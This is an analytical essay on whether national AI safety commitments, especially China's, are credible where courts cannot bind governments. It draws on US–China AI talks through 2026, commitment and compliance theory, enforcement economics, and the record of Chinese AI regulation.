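# How credible are national AI safety commitments under discretionary enforcement?

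## Background: what is being promised, and by what kind of state

A national AI safety commitment is a government's promise that AI developers on its territory will follow a rule. The rule might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious accidents, or keep training runs below an agreed size. Other governments care about such promises because AI companies compete across borders. A government that restricts its own companies puts them at a disadvantage if foreign rivals carry on as before. It therefore has to judge beforehand whether the other government's rule will change what companies do.

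That judgement is harder when the promise comes from a state whose courts cannot hold the government to its own rules. Suppose Beijing forbids Chinese companies from training models above a certain size without a safety review, and asks Washington to do the same. American officials cannot count on a Chinese judge to order the regulator to apply the rule, and they know that Chinese regulators have often enforced rules hard for a few months and then eased off. They therefore need to look beyond the rule's wording to decide whether it deserves a matching restriction on American companies.

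### Rules, pledges and obligations

People use "safety commitment" to mean a domestic rule, a company pledge, or an international obligation. A domestic rule is a law or regulation that a state applies to firms on its territory, such as China's requirement that companies register many public AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services there. The state can rewrite such a rule, or stop enforcing it, without breaking a promise to anyone abroad. A company pledge is a firm's public promise about its own conduct, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The usual penalty for dropping such a pledge is embarrassment. An international obligation is something one state owes another.

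Under Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so weak courts at home are no defence. China is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. But a state can carry out an obligation about AI only by getting its companies to comply, usually through a domestic rule. Chinese regulators and Hangzhou officials, for example, would have to enforce a treaty limit on training at a laboratory in Hangzhou. Evidence about how China enforces its domestic rules is therefore relevant to how it would carry out a treaty, although a government may try harder to keep a promise to a foreign power than to enforce a rule it made for itself.

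### Enforcement by discretion

Under discretionary enforcement, officials choose when, against whom and how hard to apply a rule, and no independent court can compel or correct their choice. An independent court is one that can rule against the government and expect it to obey. Discretionary enforcement often takes the form of campaign-style enforcement, in which central authorities order a short, intense drive against one kind of violation, with looser routine enforcement before and after it.

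States have these features to different degrees. American regulators also have plenty of discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act against a particular violation. But parties outside the federal government can sometimes force a regulator to reconsider. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states, cities and environmental organisations successfully sued the Environmental Protection Agency over its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars.

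That recourse requires a binding rule, and much federal policy on frontier AI is voluntary. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, companies' testing arrangements with the government's model-evaluation centre are voluntary, as is the pre-release review that a June 2026 executive order set up. The two countries therefore differ less on AI than a comparison of their courts would suggest.

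### What Chinese courts can and cannot do

China's constitution promises that courts will judge cases free from interference by administrative organs, public organisations or individuals, but it does not list the Communist Party. Party political-legal committees oversee courts, prosecutors and police together, and Party bodies control the appointment of senior judges. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly told judges to resist Western ideas of judicial independence.

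Lawsuits against the government are nonetheless ordinary in China. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, in force since 1990, a company can go to court to challenge a fine, the loss of a licence, or a regulator's failure to answer an application. The court can annul the decision, order the agency to decide again, or reduce a plainly improper penalty, but it cannot strike down a regulation. It also cannot review acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and a government could plausibly classify parts of an AI agreement as such acts. Suing the CAC poses a further difficulty because it is the same organisation as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, and the law provides for suits against administrative bodies, not Party ones.

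Chinese law offers very little remedy when a regulator goes easy on a favoured company, which is what a foreign government usually worries about. A court may protect a company from an excessive fine, but it will hardly ever make a reluctant regulator impose one. A plaintiff needs a legal interest of their own in the decision, so a citizen who merely believes that the CAC has approved an unsafe model has no case. Since 2017 prosecutors have had a general power to sue agencies for inaction in certain fields, including pollution and food safety, but prosecutors also answer to the Party.

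### Which states fit the description

Other states resemble China in this respect. Russian courts rarely rule against the Kremlin on matters it cares about, and since 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court has been able to declare that the country need not carry out international human-rights rulings. Vietnam's ruling Communist Party leads the courts much as China's does. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the rulers appoint senior judges. Because the Gulf monarchies are building large data centres, they would matter to an AI agreement chiefly as host states, the states where the activity being checked takes place.

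This analysis focuses mostly on China because it is the only one of these states with developers near the frontier. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the world's most powerful models are in the United States and China, with China slightly behind. There is also far more research on how enforcement works in China than in the other states, much of it on pollution, food and corruption. These findings may not apply elsewhere. The Chinese state has an unusually large and disciplined bureaucracy, so Moscow or Riyadh may not be able to make local governments do what Beijing can.

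### Three questions about credibility

A credible commitment is a promise others have reason to believe, because breaking it would cost its maker more than keeping it. For an AI safety rule under discretionary enforcement, it helps to split the matter into three questions:

1. Does the leadership want compliance?
2. Can it obtain compliance from firms and local officials?
3. Can outsiders tell?

Whether a leadership wants to enforce a rule, whether it can, and whether outsiders can tell are separate questions. A leadership may want a rule enforced but fail because a city government shields a laboratory that brings it jobs and prestige. Economists call this a principal–agent problem: the agent (the city or the firm) knows more than the principal (the central government) and wants something else. A leadership may also be able to enforce a rule but lose interest in it, for instance once its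 own companies are close to overtaking their rivals. Or a country may comply in full and get no credit abroad because outsiders cannot see what happens in its data centres. Verification, meaning the procedures and tools by which one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, addresses this last problem. It does less about a leadership changing its mind, beyond giving others earlier notice.

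Independent courts help with all three. They make it harder for a government to quietly drop its own rule, they let private plaintiffs expose officials who ignore violations, and their judgments leave a public record that foreigners can read. A state without independent courts has to find substitutes, or other states have to supply them.

### The US–China talks up to December 2026

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, rates the outcomes as modest. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months beforehand.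 The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society attributes this to the channel being run by generalist diplomats and White House security staff, without the backing of institutions that had both technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

Talks resumed when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, though the two sides' accounts differ on how firm the agreement was. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) gave the Chinese state press account, that the two leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Asia Society pointed out that Washington issued no parallel statement at the time, and Lim and Kok wrote that the leaders discussed a dialogue without formalising it.

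On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that a US-China AI dialogue now existed. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue at that month's trade consultations and placed it under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). For now, therefore, officials who mainly work on tariffs are handling the AI safety talks.

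Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and adding that China's position was the same. The visit nevertheless produced two items on AI, which appear in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes them as a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

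Beijing's list, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same two items and a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two governments' accounts agree on these points, but not on what came next.

In early November Bessent was still describing the incident channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, contain two different promises. The first covers "any military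 decisions", while the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first promise but quite possibly not the second.

In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but the readout does not mention military decisions. Trump rejected global regulation of AI that same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by the end of the month neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. It is also unclear from public reporting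 whether the round of dialogue planned for November took place. The leaders are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What these texts oblige anyone to do

The two governments have promised very little so far. In the September outcomes, they committed to talk again by a certain month and to set up a channel. They have not defined an incident, so neither side has to report any particular event, and neither has published a deadline for giving a warning or a consequence for keeping silent. The Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent described it correctly, would restrain armed forces and not AI companies. International law does not require a promise to be in writing, but without agreed wording it would be hard to say what counted as a breach. An article in China-US Focus made the related point that even if the two governments issue parallel unilateral statements,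 somebody still has to verify and enforce compliance.

Analysts disagree about how much a channel is worth on these terms. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system is attractive because it needs no prior trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. That seems right, but earlier direct lines have a patchy record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interpreted the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability more durable. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more doubtful in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Kreps said both sides want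 to avoid a catastrophe, but both also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

None of these texts requires a company in either country to test a model, report a failure or hold anything back. An agreement that did so would be new, so judging in advance whether China would keep it means looking at its record on other rules and promises. Asia Society foresees a process of at least one to two years that starts with narrow measures on risks both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. It does not expect the present talks to produce a single arms-control treaty. It also warns that neither government has yet built an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In China, several ministries and the CAC share responsibility for the subject, and none of them is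 clearly in charge of judging how dangerous a frontier model is.

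## Theory: when a promise binds a government that its own courts cannot bind

Much of the theory about whether governments keep promises comes from the history of public debt. A lender must judge in advance whether a ruler will repay, and may have no recourse if the ruler does not. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then stopped paying interest, cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and returned the money only in 1628. Judges offered little protection, since the early Stuart kings openly dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

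### Parliament, judges and the king's debts

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, used this history to ask how a ruler can make a promise believable. A ruler can build up a record of keeping promises, or accept constraints that leave no room for breaking them. They thought the first approach rarely lasts. A king who expects to borrow again values a good reputation, but a king who may lose his throne in a war cares much less about future loans and much more about money now. Rulers therefore tended to default in wartime, when their lenders had most at stake.

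After the revolution of 1688, England adopted the second way. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament assigned particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans and gained the right to audit government spending. Between 1688 and 1697, government borrowing rose more than tenfold. Part of the rise reflects need, because England was at war with France for most of those years. The later Stuarts had also borrowed large sums before these reforms, though they partly defaulted in 1672. But the government's need for money does not by itself explain why lenders were willing to lend so much more.

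North and Weingast give two reasons why the king respected the new rules even though he commanded the army. His opponents had already removed two kings and could plausibly remove a third. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to fight his war, so he had less reason to cheat. The courts mattered a great deal, but the king respected them because the people who stood to lose from a broken promise controlled something he needed.

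A foreign government that relies on a Chinese AI rule is in the same position as the lenders, except that the lenders had seats in Parliament and it has no comparable representation. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of one that relies on an American rule. Independent courts are better at making a government obey its current law than at stopping it from changing the law. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), which Chayes and Chayes (1993) cite in *On Compliance*, a US appeals court accepted that Congress could override a treaty obligation and that the other branches could not stop it.

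Foreign governments could still try to imitate the English arrangement by controlling something the other side keeps needing, such as advanced chips, and cutting off the supply if it breaks its promise. The point about war also applies to AI. If a leadership came to believe that its survival depended on having the strongest AI, its reputation for honouring agreements would do the least to restrain it, and this is when other countries would most need it to keep its promise.

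### Leaders who answer to someone

A different line of argument concerns the people who can punish a leader at home. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers political damage, which Fearon called an audience cost, and the damage grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A threat is easier to believe when abandoning it would damage the leader, so each side can learn how determined the other is before fighting starts.

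Many scholars took this to favour democracies, since voters can dismiss a leader who bluffs. Others replied that senior officials and generals may serve as an autocrat's audience. This works only if they can coordinate against the leader, they mind when he backs down, and foreigners can see that they are a real danger to him. In 1964 the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev, who did not control the secret police and so did not learn of the plot in time. Stalin controlled the secret police, and nobody could have removed him this way. In the military disputes of 1946 to 1999, states resisted threats from single-party regimes about as rarely as threats from democracies, but resisted threats from personal dictators considerably more often.

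China is a single-party state, but it has been moving towards personal rule. In 2018 its legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi Jinping has since filled the top Party bodies with allies and dismissed many senior generals. Some people in Beijing may still be able to punish him for a serious failure, but foreigners cannot easily tell whether they can, so this possibility does not make his promises more believable to them.

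Audience costs may also not matter much in any country. Studies of crises since 1945 have found hardly any clear examples. Leaders tend to avoid threats that would trap them, and the public seems to care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier.

The idea is even weaker when applied to AI promises instead of threats. An official who would despise Xi for retreating in a confrontation with Washington might well admire him for quietly breaking a promise to Washington and getting ahead. The audience also has to know about the promise. The Chinese account of the November meeting in Shenzhen left out the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, so few people in China would be able to notice a breach. A leader who wanted to use audience costs to reassure foreigners would announce a specific commitment prominently in domestic media.

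### Agreements that need no court

States have long made agreements without expecting a court to enforce them. Such an agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because it expects the others to detect a breach and respond. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has been the dominant model in research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In a single round of this game, each of two governments does best by letting its AI companies race ahead, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If the game continues, each can restrain its companies for as long as the other does the same. On this view, an international institution's main job is to tell each side what the other is doing.

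A little algebra shows what such an agreement requires. Let *g* be the one-time gain from cheating, *d* the chance that the other side detects it, and *c* what the cheat loses in each later round while the other side withholds cooperation, which it does for *n* rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next round. Cheating does not pay as long as

*g* ≤ *d* × *c* × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

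Suppose detection is certain, the response is permanent and δ is 0.95. The sum in brackets is then 19, so the agreement survives any temptation up to 19 times the loss per round. If detection is only 20 per cent likely, the limit falls to 3.8 times. If detection is certain but δ is 0.5, meaning the leader cares half as much about each round as about the one before it, the limit is 1, as it is for the king at war. Better monitoring raises *d* but does not change δ.

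Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, used a similar model of tariffs. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and consider cutting them. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side would punish a breach for two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With these numbers, even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the offence, but the punishment can take a different form from the offence.

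If China cheated on a limit to AI training, the obvious American response would be to drop the same limit. That threat would deter Beijing only if Beijing valued American restraint, and it might fail if one secret training run gave China a lead so large that it no longer minded what American companies did. The trade model avoids this problem because a country that cheats on tariffs for a year gains a year's advantage and then faces the same partner in much the same position. An AI agreement more closely resembles a trade agreement if the parties can detect a breach before training is finished.

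An agreement need not spell out the response to a breach. According to Dai, some arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no formal enforcement clauses, but the expectation of punishment for a dramatic breach helped to sustain them. Neither country had a court that could have compelled the other to comply.

### Unable, unclear or unwilling

Scholars disagree about how much of this machinery is needed because they disagree about why governments break agreements. Chayes and Chayes thought that deliberate breaches are uncommon. They argued that governments sign only what they can accept, that officials follow established rules out of habit, and that an official who proposes violating a treaty has a lot of persuading to do. They attributed most failures to unclear wording, an inability to carry out what was signed, or the time it takes to change an economy. They admitted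 that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. They assumed that states tend to comply, and defended that assumption as plausible and useful.

Their point about inability to comply applies to AI because an AI agreement would be aimed at companies. A government can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not conducting any. To cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent, it has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes regulators, technical knowledge and money. Strong states also fail to control private conduct. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had export controls and independent courts.

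Unclear wording can cause disputes even when officials are careful. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited testing the "components" of such a system. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked every proposed test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the items being tested were too weak to count as components. The rules were classified, so Soviet lawyers never saw them. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Two governments that each used unpublished tests to certify their own AI models as safe would soon have the same dispute.

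If Chayes and Chayes are right, the parties to an AI agreement should spend most of their effort on definitions, technical help and a place to discuss suspicious cases before anyone makes an accusation. They should also agree on how much compliance is enough. Police in most American states tolerate driving slightly above the speed limit, and many treaties survive similarly minor violations. But a level of noncompliance that would be acceptable under an agreement on labelling AI-generated images would be intolerable under one on models that help design pathogens.

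These explanations do not fit every treaty. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave its parties enough time, and states with more political capacity complied no better than others.

Downs and colleagues objected more fundamentally that states comply well because they mostly promise things that are easy to do. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to simpler music. You can't judge the effect of rehearsals by counting mistakes unless you also know how hard the pieces were. A treaty's equivalent of difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for example, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the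 Soviet Union finish those under construction.

When a treaty demanded more of states, they sometimes cheated deliberately. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan violated it systematically and often secretly. Some American officials knew of or suspected the Japanese violations, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding. The United States also exceeded the limits. Its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000. Confusion about the rules and a lack of technical ability do not explain these violations very well.

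The two sides explain the success of the ozone treaties differently. Chayes and Chayes use the treaties to show how obligations can grow. In 1985 governments agreed only to cooperate on research and policy. Two years later they promised to halve consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 to end it. Downs and colleagues reply that most of the early cuts came before the 1987 protocol was ratified, and that polluters had been prepared to make them voluntarily. The deep cuts to nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War are awkward for Downs and colleagues, because those cuts had little formal enforcement. They attribute them to the collapse of Soviet power. That explanation works better for the later treaties than for the one on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union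 dissolved.

This dispute affects what Washington could learn from a first, modest AI agreement. The dialogue and incident channel from September are shallow in this sense. If China keeps those promises, that will be welcome, but it will be little evidence of whether China would keep a promise to stop a company from training a more powerful model. A gradual approach could still help the two sides develop definitions and working contacts, but deeper obligations would need stronger detection and a more severe response to violations.

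For frontier AI in China, inability is probably a weaker excuse than it was for sulphur dioxide, because a regulator would have to watch only a small number of large developers, many of which the central government already knows well. The regulator may lack the expertise to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, and a breach caused by that would be forgivable. But a large training run that nobody stopped would look more like a choice by the company, local officials or Beijing.

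### When a firm complies

Even if Beijing wants compliance, companies have to find it worthwhile. The standard condition is that a firm complies when the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds its gain from violating. Suppose the gain is 1 and the penalty is 5, both counted per month. The probability then has to be above 0.2. Three ways of spending the same yearly inspection budget give very different results:

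| Inspection plan | Probability of detection | Expected penalty | Months in which the firm complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.10 in every month | 0.50 | None |
| Short campaign | 0.65 for one month, 0.05 for eleven | 3.25, then 0.25 | 1 of 12 |
| Longer, milder campaign | 0.24 for five months, 0 for seven | 1.20, then 0 | 5 of 12 |

All three plans have an average inspection probability of 0.1. The steady plan does not deter a firm with a gain of 1, because the expected penalty is only 0.1 times 5, or 0.5, even though this plan looks the most responsible. To make steady inspection work, a government would have to double the budget or raise the penalty above 10. The short campaign wastes effort on this firm, since a probability of 0.65 is far more than is needed to deter it, but it also deters firms with gains as high as 3.25. An intense campaign may therefore make sense when inspectors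 do not know how much each firm stands to gain.

Officials with discretion may overlook violations they find, so a firm considers its chance of being punished, not just its chance of being caught. If officials forgive half of the violations they find, the firm in the example complies only when the probability of detection is above 0.4. A well-connected company that expects to be forgiven every time will never comply, however often inspectors visit. Where no court can correct such favours, a company's compliance depends partly on its estimate of its own political standing, which foreign governments can hardly observe.

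### The case for crackdowns

Campaign-style enforcement can therefore be a sensible use of limited resources, and Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) set out when in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. They imagine 100 citizens, of whom 50 never commit crimes and 50 offend unless they are certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of being checked, so all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. Now suppose half of each group has brown eyes and the rest blue, and the police announce that they will check only brown-eyed people. Only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes then commit crimes, so the same number of checks halves the crime rate. Because eye colour is unrelated to criminality, the gain comes entirely from treating similar people differently and telling them so.

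Crackdowns work better than even policing when a little inspection deters hardly anyone and a lot deters many. This can happen when most firms would comply at about the same level of inspection and routine inspection falls below it. If each extra inspection deters fewer people than the last, the police should spread their effort evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues also show that when crackdowns are best, the police need at most two levels of intensity, high and low.

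The model assumes that police can commit to a plan, which may not hold for AI enforcement in China. The researchers' data come from the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police scheduled their publicised speed checks at least a month ahead and appear always to have carried them out. Chinese leaders, by contrast, may launch, redirect or end a campaign for political reasons, so firms have to guess how long it will last.

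People in the model also cannot leave the group being watched. Drivers in East Flanders could avoid a monitored motorway only by taking slow country roads, so few had reason to avoid it. Where avoidance is easier, a predictable crackdown achieves less. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston worked with police in Rajasthan, India, to assign drunk-driving checkpoints at random. In some areas the checkpoint stayed on the road where police expected to catch the most drunk drivers, and in others it rotated among three roads. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, apparently because drivers learned where they were and took another route.

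The effect of the rotating checkpoints on accidents continued for at least ninety days after the campaign ended. Dilmé and Garrett (2015) offer a theory of such "residual deterrence" in which moving enforcement resources from one offence to another is costly, so potential offenders can expect officials to keep targeting the same offence for a while after a publicised arrest. A Chinese campaign might similarly keep companies cautious for some months after inspectors leave, so the one month of compliance in the example is a minimum. Companies that have seen many campaigns may also have learned how soon they can relax.

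### Smoke and training runs

How much a month of compliance helps depends on the kind of harm. If a factory that usually emits the same amount of smoke every month stops for a month-long campaign and doesn't make up the lost production later, it emits a twelfth less that year. People benefit from that month's cleaner air even if the factory then resumes its usual emissions. Some AI rules work the same way. If a campaign makes companies label synthetic videos for a month, fewer people are deceived that month.

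A rule against training a model with dangerous abilities differs from a pollution rule because a single violation may defeat the rule's purpose. If a developer plans an illegal run for March and hears that inspectors are coming that month, it can start in April instead, so the inspection campaign only delays the run by a month. Once the run is over, the developer can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, to other machines. Fining the company afterwards does not remove the model, whereas inspectors who find a factory polluting can at least stop it from polluting further.

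Inspectors are somewhat more likely to catch a large run because it lasts for months. If they have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing it each month, they will notice a six-month run about 26 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 5, that would deter any developer that expected to gain less than about 1.3 from the whole run. A developer close to overtaking every rival would probably expect to gain much more. Using more chips to shorten the run would also give inspectors fewer months to notice it.

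## The record of AI enforcement in China

China has more binding rules on AI than most countries, but they mainly govern what AI services show to the public. Few apply to a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces its content rules often and on a large scale. It has much less to enforce on severe risks, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Other governments can therefore learn something from this record about how the CAC treats companies, but they have to guess how it would treat one that broke a limit on training.

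### Filing a model

The CAC can hold back a product mainly at filing, when the provider registers an algorithm or AI model with it. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*, date the filing requirement to March 2022, when it began to apply to recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these algorithms also had to carry out a security assessment. In January 2023 a further regulation extended filing to software that generates text, voices, images or video. Both rules depend on a product's possible influence on the public, so they cover a popular video app but not a model that is dangerously good at biology and used only inside a laboratory.

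The generative AI measures of August 2023 have the same gap. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering such services. An early draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version dropped them and left penalties mostly to older laws.

To file a chatbot, a company tests it and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks before Beijing decides. A technical document from February 2024 set out the tests. The company needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled. The listed risks start with political offences, such as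 inciting people to subvert state power, and include discrimination and breaches of trade secrets and privacy. The document also told developers to be careful with systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of this. China later turned such requirements into its first national standards on AI security. *AI Safety in China #21*, published by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, noted that these standards also concentrate on current harms.

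Filing could nonetheless help to control dangerous models, because officials can withhold approval. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has a way to control the release of a model like Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, lists a "willingness to slow model releases" among the features of current Chinese policy. Discretion is useful here because the CAC would not need a new law to stop a release that worried it, but it would also not need to explain why it approved a similar model from a favoured company.

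However, a refusal would only keep the model out of public services in China. The company could still use it internally, and it is much less clear that the company would need approval to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall a model after that.

### Labels, companions and ethics committees

Since September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have required companies to give AI-generated content a label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can open an app, make a video and look for the label. It is also the rule with the most visible enforcement. By early May 2026, the authorities had removed more than 98,000 social media accounts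 for posting unlabelled AI content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

The Cybersecurity Law has had a clause on AI since January 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause signalled the government's attention to AI but introduced no new legal requirements. In Legal Daily's *China proposes faster legislation for the healthy development of AI* (2026), however, the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng calls it a solid legal basis for making AI trustworthy and controllable. Both may be right, because regulators can cite a clause in later rules even if it imposes no requirements on companies itself.

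The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, became weaker in some respects and stricter in others after companies had seen the draft. The CAC published the draft in December 2025 and issued the final text jointly with four other agencies in April. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the two. The draft covered all human-like AI, while the final version covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction". The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, whereas the final version requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Child protection became stricter. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a parent's consent.

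This suggests that the CAC listens when companies say a requirement would be hard to carry out at scale, but resists their pressure when it cares enough about the requirement's purpose. A safety rule for frontier models would face the same pressure. Foreign negotiators should therefore look at the final text rather than at what an official promised when the draft came out.

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued a less noticed measure that requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they begin. An earlier draft had asked for a committee only "where conditions permit". Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. But the committee is the developer's own, and the developer may also hire an outside service centre to do the review. Concordia AI expects the effect to depend on standards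 that state-linked institutes have yet to write.

### The AI law that has not arrived

China has no general AI law. Filing and security assessment rest on ministry regulations, which Zhi argues the legislature should eventually raise to a higher legal rank to give them more authority. Zhi also defends the present approach of regulating one use at a time and writing a single law only once officials understand the technology better.

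In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, included faster work on a comprehensive AI law in its plan for the year. Under the legislature's more cautious plan, published the same day, the bodies concerned would do research and drafting, and legislators would review a bill as circumstances allowed. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *NDRC: China will speed up the AI law*. A deputy department head at the agency repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted that China still had no national statute on AI.

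Three days later the legislature's standing committee closed its session. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it passed laws on corruption, Antarctica, water and public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, and ratified an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Xinhua did not list an AI law. Officials have not broken a promise, since Chinese bills normally go through several readings over many months, but they have now promised three times in one year to hurry, without giving a date. Some influential people also do not want the law. Concordia AI found two April articles in state media that argued against it, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

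Several groups of legal scholars have written their own draft AI laws, including a group at Zhejiang University in October 2026. A draft that scholars at Nanjing University released in April would classify AI used in courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure as high-risk, along with AI that is capable of "social mobilization" or large-scale dissemination and could cause systemic harm. It would leave the details to later regulations, so if the legislature adopted something like it, ministries would still decide what a frontier developer has to do.

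### The 2026 campaign

The CAC runs a yearly series of internet clean-ups called *Qinglang*, or "clear and bright". The series also included AI in 2025, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a new four-month campaign against AI misuse. It covers disinformation, harm to minors, distortions of classic literature and low-grade "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

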